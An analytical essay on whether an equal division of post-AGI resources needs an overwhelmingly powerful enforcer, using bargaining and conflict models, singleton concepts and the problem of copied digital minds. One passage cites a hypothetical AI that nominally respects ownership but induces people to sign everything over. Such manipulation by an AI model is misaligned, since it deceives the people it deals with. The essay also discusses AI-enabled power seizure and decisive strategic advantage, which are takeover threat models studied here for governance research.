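# Whether guaranteeing equal resource shares after AGI requires an overwhelmingly powerful enforcer

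## What an equal-share guarantee is and what enforcing it involves

An equal-share guarantee is a proposed rule that would give every person the same claim on the wealth that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring, regardless of how much power they have. It would apply after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. Many who discuss the proposal expect AGI to lead to superintelligence (ASI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in nearly every field they care about. Such a system would outperform whole organisations as well as individuals.

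Most people now have some leverage because others need their work. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sets out a common argument that industrial economies needed literate, urban workers, who could organise and strike if elites refused them political representation. Once robots do all the work, people will lose that leverage, which is why they might need a guarantee.

Making AI obedient would not guarantee equal shares, because whoever gives the orders could use it to take more. An *intent-aligned* AI tries to do what its controllers want, whether that is to respect everyone's share or to enlarge their own. Developers could instead aim for an AI that does not simply follow orders. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's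 blog post about the scenario, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), describes a period of debate over how far the AIs should follow government orders, the general will of humanity, or their own search for moral truth.

The *equal-share baseline* is the rule that every person has the same claim on post-AGI resources, however much power they hold. The alternative is *power-weighted bargaining*, in which each party gets what its strength lets it demand. Take two countries with equal populations and 100 units of resources between them. Suppose the stronger one could start a conflict and end up with 70 units after subtracting its losses from the fighting. Under power-weighted bargaining, it would refuse any offer below 70. Under the equal-share baseline it gets 50, so it could gain 20 units by breaking the rule. An enforcer has to make the attempt fail or make the country lose more than it gains.

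Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that schemes giving everyone an equal say can fail as a basis for cooperation, because a powerful party with good alternatives gets no more weight than a party with none and may decline to take part. Weights based on bargaining strength avoid this problem, but in their view such weights come "perilously close" to the principle that might makes right and offer no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable. Some commentators expect a few governments and companies to agree on an ad hoc split that favours themselves, while others think equal shares could win support because they stand out as the obvious choice.

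### What people might share

Trammell and Ho of Epoch AI sort the main redistribution proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and firms that would generate most income after AGI. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and citizens influence the underlying capital only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund gives them a little more control because the state owns shares in firms on their behalf, and can collect dividends and vote as a shareholder wherever those firms move. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves. Universal basic services, the least common proposal, would provide goods such as food and housing directly.

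Trammell and Ho place capital fitted with "kill switches" at the far end of their scale. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and a device for directing it, shutting it down or destroying it. They concede that the idea might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly. It is still instructive because it moves part of the enforcement to the people the guarantee protects, who could switch off a machine even if they could not go on strike.

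The taxonomy sets aside how the state would raise the revenue after AGI and what percentage of national income it would take. This is sensible for comparing benefits with one another, but it leaves out most of the enforcement question, because raising the revenue means taking resources from whoever controls the most productive machines.

A guarantee could also cover AI capacity itself. In *AI 2040*, the government pays every citizen a dividend tied to the supply of computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and rises 64-fold to $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for extreme deflation. A fixed cash payment would have given citizens a rapidly shrinking share of the economy over those two years.

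In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that the overwhelming majority of future resources lie beyond Earth, even counting only the Solar System, so existing borders and property titles settle little about who should own them. They tentatively suggest two minimums: everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and living humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10%, with a broad distribution. For about eight billion people, a quadrillionth each adds up to roughly eight millionths of the total. Dividing the 10% evenly would give each person some 12,500 times as much as the first minimum. Bostrom and Shulman consider the case for the second minimum weaker than the case for the first. Neither requires equality, since a person could own vastly more than the minimum.

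*AI 2040* ends with a division of the galaxies. The AI Futures Project moved this material, including the auctions that decide who gets how many, from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement, partly because it worried about how policymakers in Washington would react. In the epilogue, claims on space are distributed broadly and people can then trade them for assets on Earth, so some end up using wealth from before AGI to buy permanent ownership of galaxies. One plan sets aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. *AI 2040* also raises the possibility of releasing resources in stages, with 10% released now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

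Critics objected in 2026 that the epilogue treats a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by present standards, as a tolerable outcome. They argue that extra mansions bring a person little, but a thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one. If energy can be turned into computation, and computation into years of experience, then the owner of a single galaxy dies about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. The critics also fear that people who expect to keep whatever they hold when AGI arrives will have a motive to grab as much as they can beforehand and to fight safety measures that delay them. The scenario itself includes a similar point, that people will spend the transition jockeying for position if they expect bargaining power to settle the division.

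One remedy the critics propose is a ban on selling shares, which would also have to be enforced. Another is to allocate only the resources within 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell, 1,000 light years deep, to a later competition or civic process.

Dividing space among states in proportion to their populations could give an autocrat permanent control over an enormous number of future people, even though the shares per person would be equal. The equal-share baseline therefore has to give claims to individuals and protect them from their own governments as well as from foreign ones.

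### The tasks of enforcement

Much of this discussion assumes that once people have claims to resources, others will respect them. The essay *dos capital* makes this assumption explicit. It reconstructs an argument in which inequality grows without limit and successful investors end up owning galaxies, which works only if everyone keeps respecting private property indefinitely and at any scale. An equal-share guarantee likewise requires everyone to keep respecting each other's shares, including parties who would do better without the guarantee.

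An *enforcer* is any person, body, coalition or AI system that detects breaches of the equal-share guarantee and stops or reverses them. To do this, it first needs a list of the people who hold a claim. Registers of births and deaths provide most of this information today, but digital people would make the list much harder to keep.

An army crossing a border is easy to detect, but other breaches leave less trace. *on owning galaxies*, a 2026 essay whose author doubts that human property rights would survive superintelligence, describes an AI that nominally respects ownership but finds some legally binding way to get people to sign everything over. An enforcer that checks only the paperwork would find a valid contract. Bostrom and Shulman discuss cyberattacks on robotic infrastructure, which could transfer valuable assets to the attacker instead of destroying them. They consider it unclear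 whether such attacks will become easier or harder to trace.

The most serious breach might begin as ordinary growth. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow to the point of overwhelming military dominance may be likelier than an immediate attack with heavy losses, and that coercion could become easy once somebody has won the race. Unclaimed material in space is the obvious resource for such growth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a single country or company could grab unowned resources within the Solar System and so turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one. An enforcer would therefore have to monitor unowned resources as well as the shares people already hold, or it would notice the breach too late.

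Stopping a breach then takes force, or some other way of making the violator give in, where the breach happens. Reversing one can take more, because the violator may have used the stolen resources to arm itself. Distance makes both harder. To address this, the *AI 2040* supplement suggests sending a watchman ASI with every probe that leaves to colonise another star system, an idea that Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops.

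Enforcement has to continue while the balance of strength shifts. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from the scenario: if the United States grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, the United States is nine times bigger after ten years. This assumes that the two economies start at the same size. The ratio between them then rises by a factor of 1.25 (2.5 divided by 2) each year, and 1.25 to the tenth power is about 9.3. An arrangement that neither side could profitably break in the first year may be profitable for the larger side to break in the tenth. Bostrom and Shulman also argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep their historical frequency but run at digital speed, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them within one normal lifespan.

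The burden of enforcement depends on what the guarantee promises. A one-off grant of capital is the easiest to enforce. Officials count the population once and hand over the assets, and afterwards the enforcer protects ordinary property rights. If one recipient invests well and another spends everything, the resulting inequality doesn't violate the guarantee.

A continuing income requires more enforcement than a one-time transfer, because the strong have to pay again every year and somebody has to update the list of recipients each time. Trammell and Ho say the usual worry about basic income is that it would be fragile, since it lasts only if the state keeps supporting people whose labour is worth little and firms stay beholden to the state. They suspect this is too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute.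 But those countries still depend on the work of most of their other citizens, so they are a weaker precedent for a world in which hardly anyone's labour matters.

A staged release also requires the enforcer to guard the resources not yet distributed. Under the 10% schedule, 90% of the resources lie unallocated for the first century and 80% for the following nine hundred years. The parties can see these resources, and will meanwhile have made very unequal use of the first instalment. If the intervals kept growing tenfold, the tenth and last release would fall ten billion years from now. The schedule lets people correct the mistakes of one round before the next, which a single grant does not allow, but the enforcer must remain both capable and honest for as long as anything is left to distribute.

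### Who counts as a person

Any rule that pays per person gives people an incentive to multiply. Suppose *N* people hold equal claims on a fixed fund, and one of them makes *k* copies of herself who pool their claims with hers. Together they control (*k* + 1)/(*N* + *k*) of the fund. If there are eight billion people and she makes eight billion copies, her group controls about half the fund, and everyone else's share has halved without any theft.

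Digital minds (conscious or person-like beings that run on computers) might multiply quickly, which biological people cannot do. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, lists reasons to expect their numbers to grow fast. They would be cheap to copy, and by the time developers can create one, they will probably have enough computing power to run many, for instance by reusing the hardware from training. Shulman and Bostrom consider the effect on a basic income. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim as humans, an equal stipend falls below what a human needs to live on, towards the much lower cost of running a machine. Dividing the money by benefit would hardly help humans, since a sum that keeps one of them alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. *Questions about and Objections to Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a reply on the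 EA Forum, argues that governments could fairly pay humans more because humans need more to survive. That may be right, but it would guarantee everyone subsistence rather than an equal share, and the total bill would still grow with the number of minds.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the remedy by imagining that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict this, because otherwise a few enthusiasts would bankrupt any welfare system. Governments might require a bond to cover each new person's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that someone who makes exact duplicates of herself might have to share her voting power with them. The same rule would work for resources. She and her copies would hold 1/*N* between them, however many she made.

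This settles the easy case, but copies diverge as they live different lives, and after some decades it becomes hard to defend the claim that they are all one person. Somebody could also design new minds that are copies of nobody yet reliably take their maker's side. To handle these cases, an enforcer would have to judge where a mind came from and whether anyone had engineered its loyalties. Bostrom and Shulman accept this consequence and argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. The enforcer would therefore need the power to inspect most of the economy as well as count people.

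A list that closes on a fixed date would avoid the problem, but it would leave out everyone born afterwards unless the original holders pass something on. *AI 2040* largely avoids the issue. According to one of its footnotes, the average person's real wealth rises roughly 200-fold in the 2030s, in step with world output, partly because the human population grows slowly.

### What "overwhelmingly powerful" can mean

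Writers on AI most often discuss the power to count, inspect and overrule the strong in terms of a singleton, a broader concept than world government. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

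The definition of a singleton leaves largely open who makes decisions and how. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart could all qualify. A singleton may contain many different independent people who pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom imagines a machine that inhabitants hardly notice day to day because it only maintains certain background conditions, such as security.

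One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton has no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough people have adopted the code and can monitor one another well enough, those still outside do better by joining, and the code may become universal. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. The term can therefore cover strong global norms that provide for their own enforcement as well as a tyranny. According to the EA Forum's entry on the concept, humanity must "behave roughly like a coherent agent" to qualify.

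A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, even if they unite. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Dominating rivals can also be much harder than destroying them. A state that could ruin every other state, but would perish in the attempt, can make a terrible threat but cannot run the world. A decisive strategic advantage differs from a singleton, which is a way of organising the world rather than a capability that one party holds. A party with the advantage could set up a singleton or decline to.

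The claim that equal shares need an "overwhelmingly powerful enforcer" therefore has three readings:

1. One body can defeat everyone else combined. This is a *dominant enforcer*, and it holds a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The world has a single decision process at the top, whoever takes part in it. This is a singleton in Bostrom's sense.
3. No such body exists, but anyone who breaks the rule reliably meets a coalition stronger than they are. This is a form of *distributed enforcement*, in which many parties or systems do the work and none of them could defeat the rest together.

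Suppose five equally strong powers settle every major question by a binding vote and act together against any member that disobeys. They have a single decision process, yet none of them could beat the other four. Even without the vote or any common government, a lone violator would still face four times its own strength if each power were committed to joining in against any that seized another's share. That protection depends on the other four actually joining in, and it fails if three of the five decide to rob the remaining two.

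For equal shares, it is hard to distinguish a single decision process from a reliable coalition. Whoever keeps everyone's resources equal controls taxation and the allocation of territory, which are the examples Bostrom gives of a singleton's second power. A coalition that did this reliably for the whole world, and could also fend off every threat to itself, would come close to being a singleton by definition. Saying that the guarantee needs a singleton in this broad sense therefore means little more than that the guarantee has to work everywhere. The claim that it needs a dominant enforcer is much stronger, because it means everyone else must be helpless against the body that protects them.

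## When an equal division holds without an enforcer, and how AI changes this

An equal division needs no enforcer if nobody expects to gain by breaking it. Suppose *N* parties each hold 1/*N* of all resources, and one of them considers fighting the others for everything. It wins with probability *p* and otherwise loses its share, and the fight destroys a fraction *d* of the total. A risk-neutral party, meaning one that cares only about the average amount it would end up with, attacks if

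*p*(1 − *d*) > 1/*N*

The left side is what the party expects to get from fighting, and the right side is what it already has. With two parties and a fight that destroys a fifth of everything, a party does better on average by attacking if *p* exceeds 0.625. With ten parties, the threshold falls to 0.125, because the attacker risks a tenth of the total to win four fifths of it.

The ten-party threshold is low, but it is also harder to reach, because a party must beat nine others instead of one. If ten equally strong parties fought until one had everything, each would have a 10% chance of winning, and none would want to start. With either two or ten parties, the threshold is 1.25 times the chance that a party of average strength would have. That ratio, 1/(1 − *d*), depends only on how much the fight destroys. If fighting destroyed nothing, any advantage would make an attack worthwhile.

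Parties are more cautious if extra resources matter less to them the more they have. If value rises only with the square root of resources, for example, the thresholds for attacking rise to about 0.79 for two parties and 0.35 for ten. Not everyone would value space this way. The critics of *AI 2040* think a thousand galaxies are worth about a thousand times as much as one. Caution also protects the other parties only while the outcome is uncertain. A party that is sure to win attacks whenever more than 1/*N* of the total would survive the fight, however it values resources. To deter it, the fight would have to destroy at least half of the total with two parties and 90% with ten.

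The inequality's biggest omission is coalitions. The other parties could unite against the attacker, which lowers *p*, or some of them could join the attacker for part of the loot. An attacker can also rob a single neighbour. If everyone else stays out, it risks one share to win two, less the damage, and the threshold returns to 0.625 however many parties there are.

The weaker side may also give in before anyone fights. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) analyzes a game in which one side makes the other a single offer. Suppose the stronger side would win a fight with probability *p* = 0.8, and fighting would destroy a share *d* = 0.2 of the resources. The stronger side expects 0.64 from fighting, so it refuses anything less. The weaker side expects 0.16 from fighting but keeps 0.36 if it concedes 0.64, so it concedes. The 0.2 it gains by conceding is what the fight would have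 destroyed. As long as fighting destroys resources and both sides know the odds, the weaker side does better by conceding whatever the stronger side expects to get from fighting.

Peace can therefore last without an enforcer even when an equal division does not. With *d* = 0.2, an even split between two parties survives only if each side's chance of winning is between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, the stronger side can get more than half by threatening to fight, which is power-weighted bargaining.

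### When power shifts

If giving in is always better than a costly fight, it is odd that wars happen. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main explanations for wars between rational states. To get a better deal, states may hide how strong or determined they are, so neither side can find the terms both would accept. Or they may know the terms but be unable to trust each other to keep them, which is the *commitment problem*.

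Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually punish a cheat the next time, but repetition doesn't help here because the victim may be dead.

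The problem gets worse when one side is growing stronger. Suppose two parties hold half each and have even odds in a fight today, but from the next period on, one of them would win with probability 0.9. A fight destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner keeps the rest for good. If the declining party attacks now, it expects 0.4 in each later period. If it waits, its rival will be able to demand at least 0.72, leaving it at most 0.28. Both would rather keep half each forever than fight today, when each expects only 0.4. But the declining party attacks anyway, because even if its rival promises to stick to the even split, it will have an incentive to demand more once it is stronger.

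The basic case for an enforcer is that both parties would be better off if it could hold the rising party to its promise.

Powell gives a general condition for when bargaining must break down. Each party can secure some amount by force. The *bargaining surplus* is whatever remains of the total after subtracting both of these amounts, and it exists because fighting is wasteful. If the amount that the rising party can secure grows by more than the surplus in one period, no peaceful division survives. In the two-party game, if both are patient enough, the condition becomes

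Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the increase in the rising party's chance of winning. With *d* = 0.2 the limit is 25 percentage points, and the example's jump of 40 points exceeds it. If fighting destroys half of everything or more, no shift is large enough.

Whether the declining party fights depends on its patience, because the rising party can offer it everything for one period and demand more afterwards. If each party values the next period at 90% of the present one, the declining party expects 4 units in total from fighting and at most 3.52 from waiting, so it fights. At 80%, it expects 2 units from fighting and up to 2.12 from waiting, so it accepts the offer even though it will grow weaker.

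Whether a shift in power starts a war depends more on its speed than on its final size. If the same 40 points arrived in four steps of 10, each step would be well under the limit and neither party would have to fight. But the equal division would still end, because the declining party would concede a little more at each step until its rival held at least 0.72.

In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. Fearon argues that Russia couldn't credibly have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger, though he doubts that this alone caused the war. *Preventive war* of this kind requires no hatred or misunderstanding, so better communication would not remove the danger.

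Both models imply that a rising party keeps the peace, because it gains by waiting. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points to weak but rising states that went to war anyway, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Someone trying to protect equal shares would have to watch rising parties as well as those falling behind.

A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem even if neither side is growing. Suppose whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, and *d* is still 0.2. Each side then expects 0.52 from striking first, and with only 1 to divide, no split, equal or unequal, gives both enough to hold back. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a party that decides to negotiate lets its opponent strike first. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often so large. European leaders had extreme views about the benefits of attacking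 first in July 1914, yet they had been living in peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

Sometimes the resource being divided also makes its holder stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Computing power, energy and robot factories would also make their holders stronger after AGI, so moving from an unequal division to an equal one would change who could win a fight. Powell finds that when both sides are patient, a transfer must change the chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) in one step to make war certain, which is again 25 percentage points when *d* = 0.2. Smaller steps avoid the war, but the side that gains from each one can still ask for more.

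Fearon notes that the rising party may want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, so that others have less reason to attack it. European powers once customarily let their rivals make compensating gains when one of them acquired territory. A country with a large lead in AI could likewise share computing power or delay building more. It would have to do so before the lead became overwhelming, while the others could still hurt it.

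Powell also argues that the cost of staying armed may lead a party that could deter its rival indefinitely to prefer one war that ends the threat. Suppose two parties hold half each and have even odds of winning, with *d* = 0.2. Each expects 0.4 from fighting. If each had to spend more than 0.1 per period on weapons, a fifth of its share, it would prefer war to peace, provided the winner could then disarm. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the unending cost of deterring the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The United States kept spending on deterrence, and no such war occurred.

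### How decisive a fight is

A party's chance of winning depends on how much strength it brings and how much an advantage counts. In the contest model that Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, uses, each side's success depends on its fighting effort raised to an exponent *m*, the decisiveness parameter. If the two sides put in efforts *F*₁ and *F*₂, the first one's chance of winning is

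*F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ)

One can also read a party's chance of winning as its share of the disputed resources. A party that puts in three times its rival's effort wins 63% of the time at *m* = 0.5, 75% at *m* = 1, and about 96% at *m* = 3.

Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Everyone divides their effort between using what they hold and fighting to keep or enlarge it. He finds that anarchy lasts only if returns to fighting effort diminish strongly and incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to remain viable. Otherwise it gives way to formless disorder, which he calls "amorphy", or to a more organised system such as a hierarchy. A hierarchy would bring an enforcer, but not one chosen for its commitment to equal shares.

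Suppose two parties always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, and each round they divide the next income in proportion to their success. Small inequalities then shrink if *m* is below 1 but grow if it is above 1, in which case any accident that gives one side a slight lead ends an equal division. For example, if one party starts with 10% more than the other, at *m* = 0.5 its lead shrinks to about 5% after one round and 2% after two. At *m* = 3, it has 1.33 times as much as the other after one round, 2.4 times after two, 13 times after three and over 2,000 times after four.

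Higher decisiveness *m* also makes arming more tempting. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a fund worth 1 and can buy fighting effort at a constant price. For *m* up to 2, each spends *m*/4 in equilibrium. At *m* = 1 they use up half the fund between them, leaving each with a quarter on average, and at *m* = 2 they use up all of it. They would still be equal, but even the quarter each has left at *m* = 1 may not be enough to live on, in which case Hirshleifer's income condition fails.

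Papazyan (2026) models power as an asset that people accumulate over generations and that raises their chance of winning conflicts over resources. Depending on the conditions, a society can move towards equality, oligarchy or dictatorship. But in large societies with unchecked political competition, power and resources generally end up with a few people. Papazyan infers that present trends towards concentration will not correct themselves. Because the result describes what happens without checks, it supports some kind of enforcement but doesn't settle whether a single body has to provide it.

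### When the strong can gang up

The economist James Jordan's "pillage game" lets any group of players combine, a possibility the attack inequality leaves out. In *Pillage and property* (2006), any coalition can rob any less powerful one, at no cost and with certain success. In the terms of the earlier models, fighting destroys nothing and the slightest advantage is decisive. In the version relevant here, a coalition's power is its members' total wealth. The game has a fixed amount of wealth and a finite number of players, and distance plays no role.

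Suppose three players each have a third of the resources. Any two can rob the third player and end up with half each. They are then evenly matched, so neither can rob the other, and the player with nothing has no power. Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, shows that theft is impossible only when one player owns everything or two own half each.

Four equal players can keep an equal division without an enforcer if they look ahead. Three of them could rob the fourth and hold a third of the wealth each, but two of those three could then rob the other, who would have helped bring about their own ruin. Alternatively, two players could rob one while the last stays out of it. The two robbers would then hold three quarters of the wealth, enough to take the rest. A bystander who sees this coming sides with the victim, and two against two is a tie. Either robbery therefore depends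 on the help or inaction of a player who would lose by it in the end.

Jordan makes this precise with von Neumann and Morgenstern's concept of a *stable set*. Robbery cannot turn one division in the set directly into another, but every division outside the set can be turned into one inside it by some robbery. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung 2008) restates Jordan's theorem that when wealth is power, there is exactly one stable set. It consists of all divisions in which each share is zero or a whole-number power of one half, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. An equal division is therefore stable only if the number of holders is a power of two, so four equal quarters are stable and three equal thirds are not.

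Under Jordan's assumptions, an equal division among eight billion people would not be stable, because eight billion is not a power of two. The largest power of two below it is 2³², or about 4.29 billion. That many people would hold 54% of the wealth, so they could band together, rob the remaining 3.7 billion, and divide everything equally among themselves. Their division would be stable. Real politics doesn't depend on such arithmetic, but the example shows how fragile the balance is, since a single birth or death can upset an exact tie. Jordan's later paper *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) describes the balance of power as "typically too delicate" to support every efficient division, although a broader notion of stability can do so for many ways of measuring power.

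Changing the assumptions makes the results even less reassuring. In *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023) give each player some fixed strength besides its wealth, and allow these strengths to differ. With three players, they find that a stable set often doesn't exist. When every division is open to some robbery, the only possible stable set contains three divisions, and in each of them two players get half each and the third gets nothing. Unequal strength doesn't shift these shares towards the stronger players, but if the differences are large enough, no stable set exists.

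Equality is not secure either when the larger group wins and wealth only breaks ties. Jordan and Obadia study this version of the game in *Stable sets in majority pillage games* and find no stable set that treats everyone alike when the number of players is even and at least four. Jung puts the players in separate regions, where they can combine their power only after travelling to the same place. With four players and two regions, there is no stable set. But if the players can forecast how each robbery will play out, the results are similar to those of Jordan's original game.

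The four equal players are therefore safe only if potential robbers and bystanders all foresee the same sequence of events and act on it. A player who wrongly expects to be among the final winners may join a robbery that it should refuse. The game also does not allow coalitions that bind their members in advance to punish robbers, although such coalitions could be much more stable.

### How AI changes the speed

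AI could make power shift faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. In early 2025, the paper estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold per year. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, and improvements made after the main training run added roughly another threefold gain. Together, these trends increased the effective computation behind the best models more than 30-fold per year.

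If military strength grew at that rate, a lead of about eight weeks would be enough to break an equal division between two parties at *m* = 1 and *d* = 0.2. This estimate surely exaggerates the danger, because a better model doesn't instantly produce more missiles or factories, and a country behind in AI may still have nuclear weapons.

The growth rates in *AI 2040* are more cautious, and raise the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese economy by a factor of 1.25 a year. Suppose the two countries start equal and strength is proportional to the size of the economy. With *d* = 0.2, the US gains an incentive to break an even split in the third year if *m* = 1, and after about nine months if *m* = 3. But its chance of winning never rises by 25 points within one year, so war isn't unavoidable under Powell's condition. If the countries renegotiate every year, China can avoid war by giving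 up a little more each time, but the equal division still ends within a few years.

Whether an equal division holds depends heavily on how quickly the parties can renegotiate. If a new deal takes two years and *m* = 3, the larger side's chance of winning rises by 29 points between one deal and the next, which exceeds the limit of 25. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that faster technological progress does not speed up human deliberation or the schedules of institutions. They imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. They conclude that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before rapid progress begins.

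*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that hidden information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack. A state that expects to become helpless has little to lose by acting early. It might even attack a rival that sincerely intends to share everything equally, because it cannot rely on that intention lasting.

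Rivals may not know how far behind they are. AI companies have unreleased models that are more capable than their public ones, so public releases are a poor guide to the balance of power.

Fearon's example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan suggests how dangerous this can be. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own army, but it couldn't easily correct Russia's mistake. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI company or government with a secret lead would face the same difficulty. It could prove its strength by revealing what its models can do, but this might help others catch up or prepare a defence.

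### Decisiveness and the cost of attack

Nobody can measure *m* for a war between powers with AGI, because none has taken place. AI could raise *m* if the better system consistently finds weaknesses that the other side cannot repair in time, because a modest lead would then decide almost every encounter. AI could also lower *m* if the weaker side can hide its weapons or repair damage cheaply, because even a large advantage in planning may then bring little. Current gaps between models on coding or science tests don't settle this, since a model that scores twice as high may be much less or much more than twice as useful in a war.

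Fearon distinguishes several things people mean by an advantage for the attacker. If attacking raises a side's chance of winning, it creates a commitment problem. If attacking merely costs less than defending, it leaves less room for a deal but doesn't create a commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war may become less attractive to states that care mainly about survival. A claim that AI favours attackers could mean any of these, and the last would help keep the shares as they are.

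AI's effect on *d* is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers of rapid progress. A weapon that devastates everyone's territory raises *d* and so discourages an attacker that wants to own the world afterwards. Precise weapons could lower *d* by letting an attacker capture factories intact. The cyberattacks that Bostrom and Shulman discuss would push *d* close to zero, because they transfer assets to the attacker instead of destroying them.

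| Share of the total that a fight destroys | With two parties, attack pays if the chance of winning exceeds | With ten parties, attack pays if it exceeds | Shift in one period that makes war unavoidable between two patient parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.105 | More than 5 points |
| 20% | 0.625 | 0.125 | More than 25 points |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.17 | More than 67 points |
| 50% | Never pays | 0.20 | None |

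If fighting would destroy only 5% of the resources, an equal division between two parties fails once either has slightly better than even odds of winning. Less destructive fighting also makes Powell's condition much easier to meet, so the same rate of AI progress becomes more dangerous. Fast progress combined with precise attacks that do little damage would threaten equal shares far more than either would alone.

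Defences can lower the attacker's chance of winning or make whatever it captures worthless. Both are harder if the attacker can strike before anyone detects it.

### The lost leverage of workers and soldiers

The calculations so far treat each party as a single decision-maker, but most people would hold their shares inside a state. Rulers have had reason to protect people partly because they were useful, as in the argument about industrial workers that Trammell and Ho set out. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar argument that also covers entrepreneurs. Once AI can do the work of both groups cheaply, governments lose a major reason to keep their citizens satisfied.

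The essay also gives reasons for hope. Existing democracies might continue for a while out of habit. Power might be spread among several large AI companies, or among many smaller institutions with open-source models, so that nobody could unite 51% of the powerful actors for a coup. The government might also control enough AI to be safe from a coup. Voters could then tax the owners of capital until wealth evened out, which the essay describes as quite likely.

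Jordan's game makes the 51% argument look weaker. In that game, a coalition with more than half the power can always form unless one player owns everything or two players own half each. The coup doesn't happen because some members of the coalition expect to be its next victims, or because nobody can agree on who belongs to it. If negotiating became easier and AI companies and governments could make binding agreements among themselves about how to divide what they seized, this protection might disappear.

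Soldiers have also had leverage, because a ruler who wants to seize other people's shares needs many people to carry out the orders, and any of them can refuse, desert or side with the victims. The prospect of mass refusal lowers *p* in the attack inequality. An army of intent-aligned robots would follow its controllers, so a ruler would need the agreement of far fewer people. Fearon notes that leaders may enjoy the gains from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Robots would reduce those losses, since fewer soldiers would die, but citizens would then have less reason to resist a war from which only the leaders gain.

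Powell's model connects this weakness at home with conflict abroad. A ruling faction has to give the excluded faction at least enough of the state's resources to prevent a coup or civil war. Winning a war makes the ruling faction more likely to stay in power. Suppose it has an even chance of staying in power during peace and a 90% chance after a victory, that the state would win a war half the time, and that fighting destroys a fifth of the resources. If the excluded faction can insist on 40%, there is a peaceful deal that both the rulers and the foreign state prefer to war. If it can only insist on less than about 19%, no such deal exists, because the rulers keep so much by holding office that they prefer war to the risk of losing office in peacetime.

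AGI could lower λ by making the excluded faction's work and military service unnecessary. If each faction instead had a secure half of the resources, holding office would bring the rulers nothing extra, which would remove this motive for war. But the equal division would already have to hold inside the state, and the excluded faction can no longer secure it by threatening to strike or rebel.

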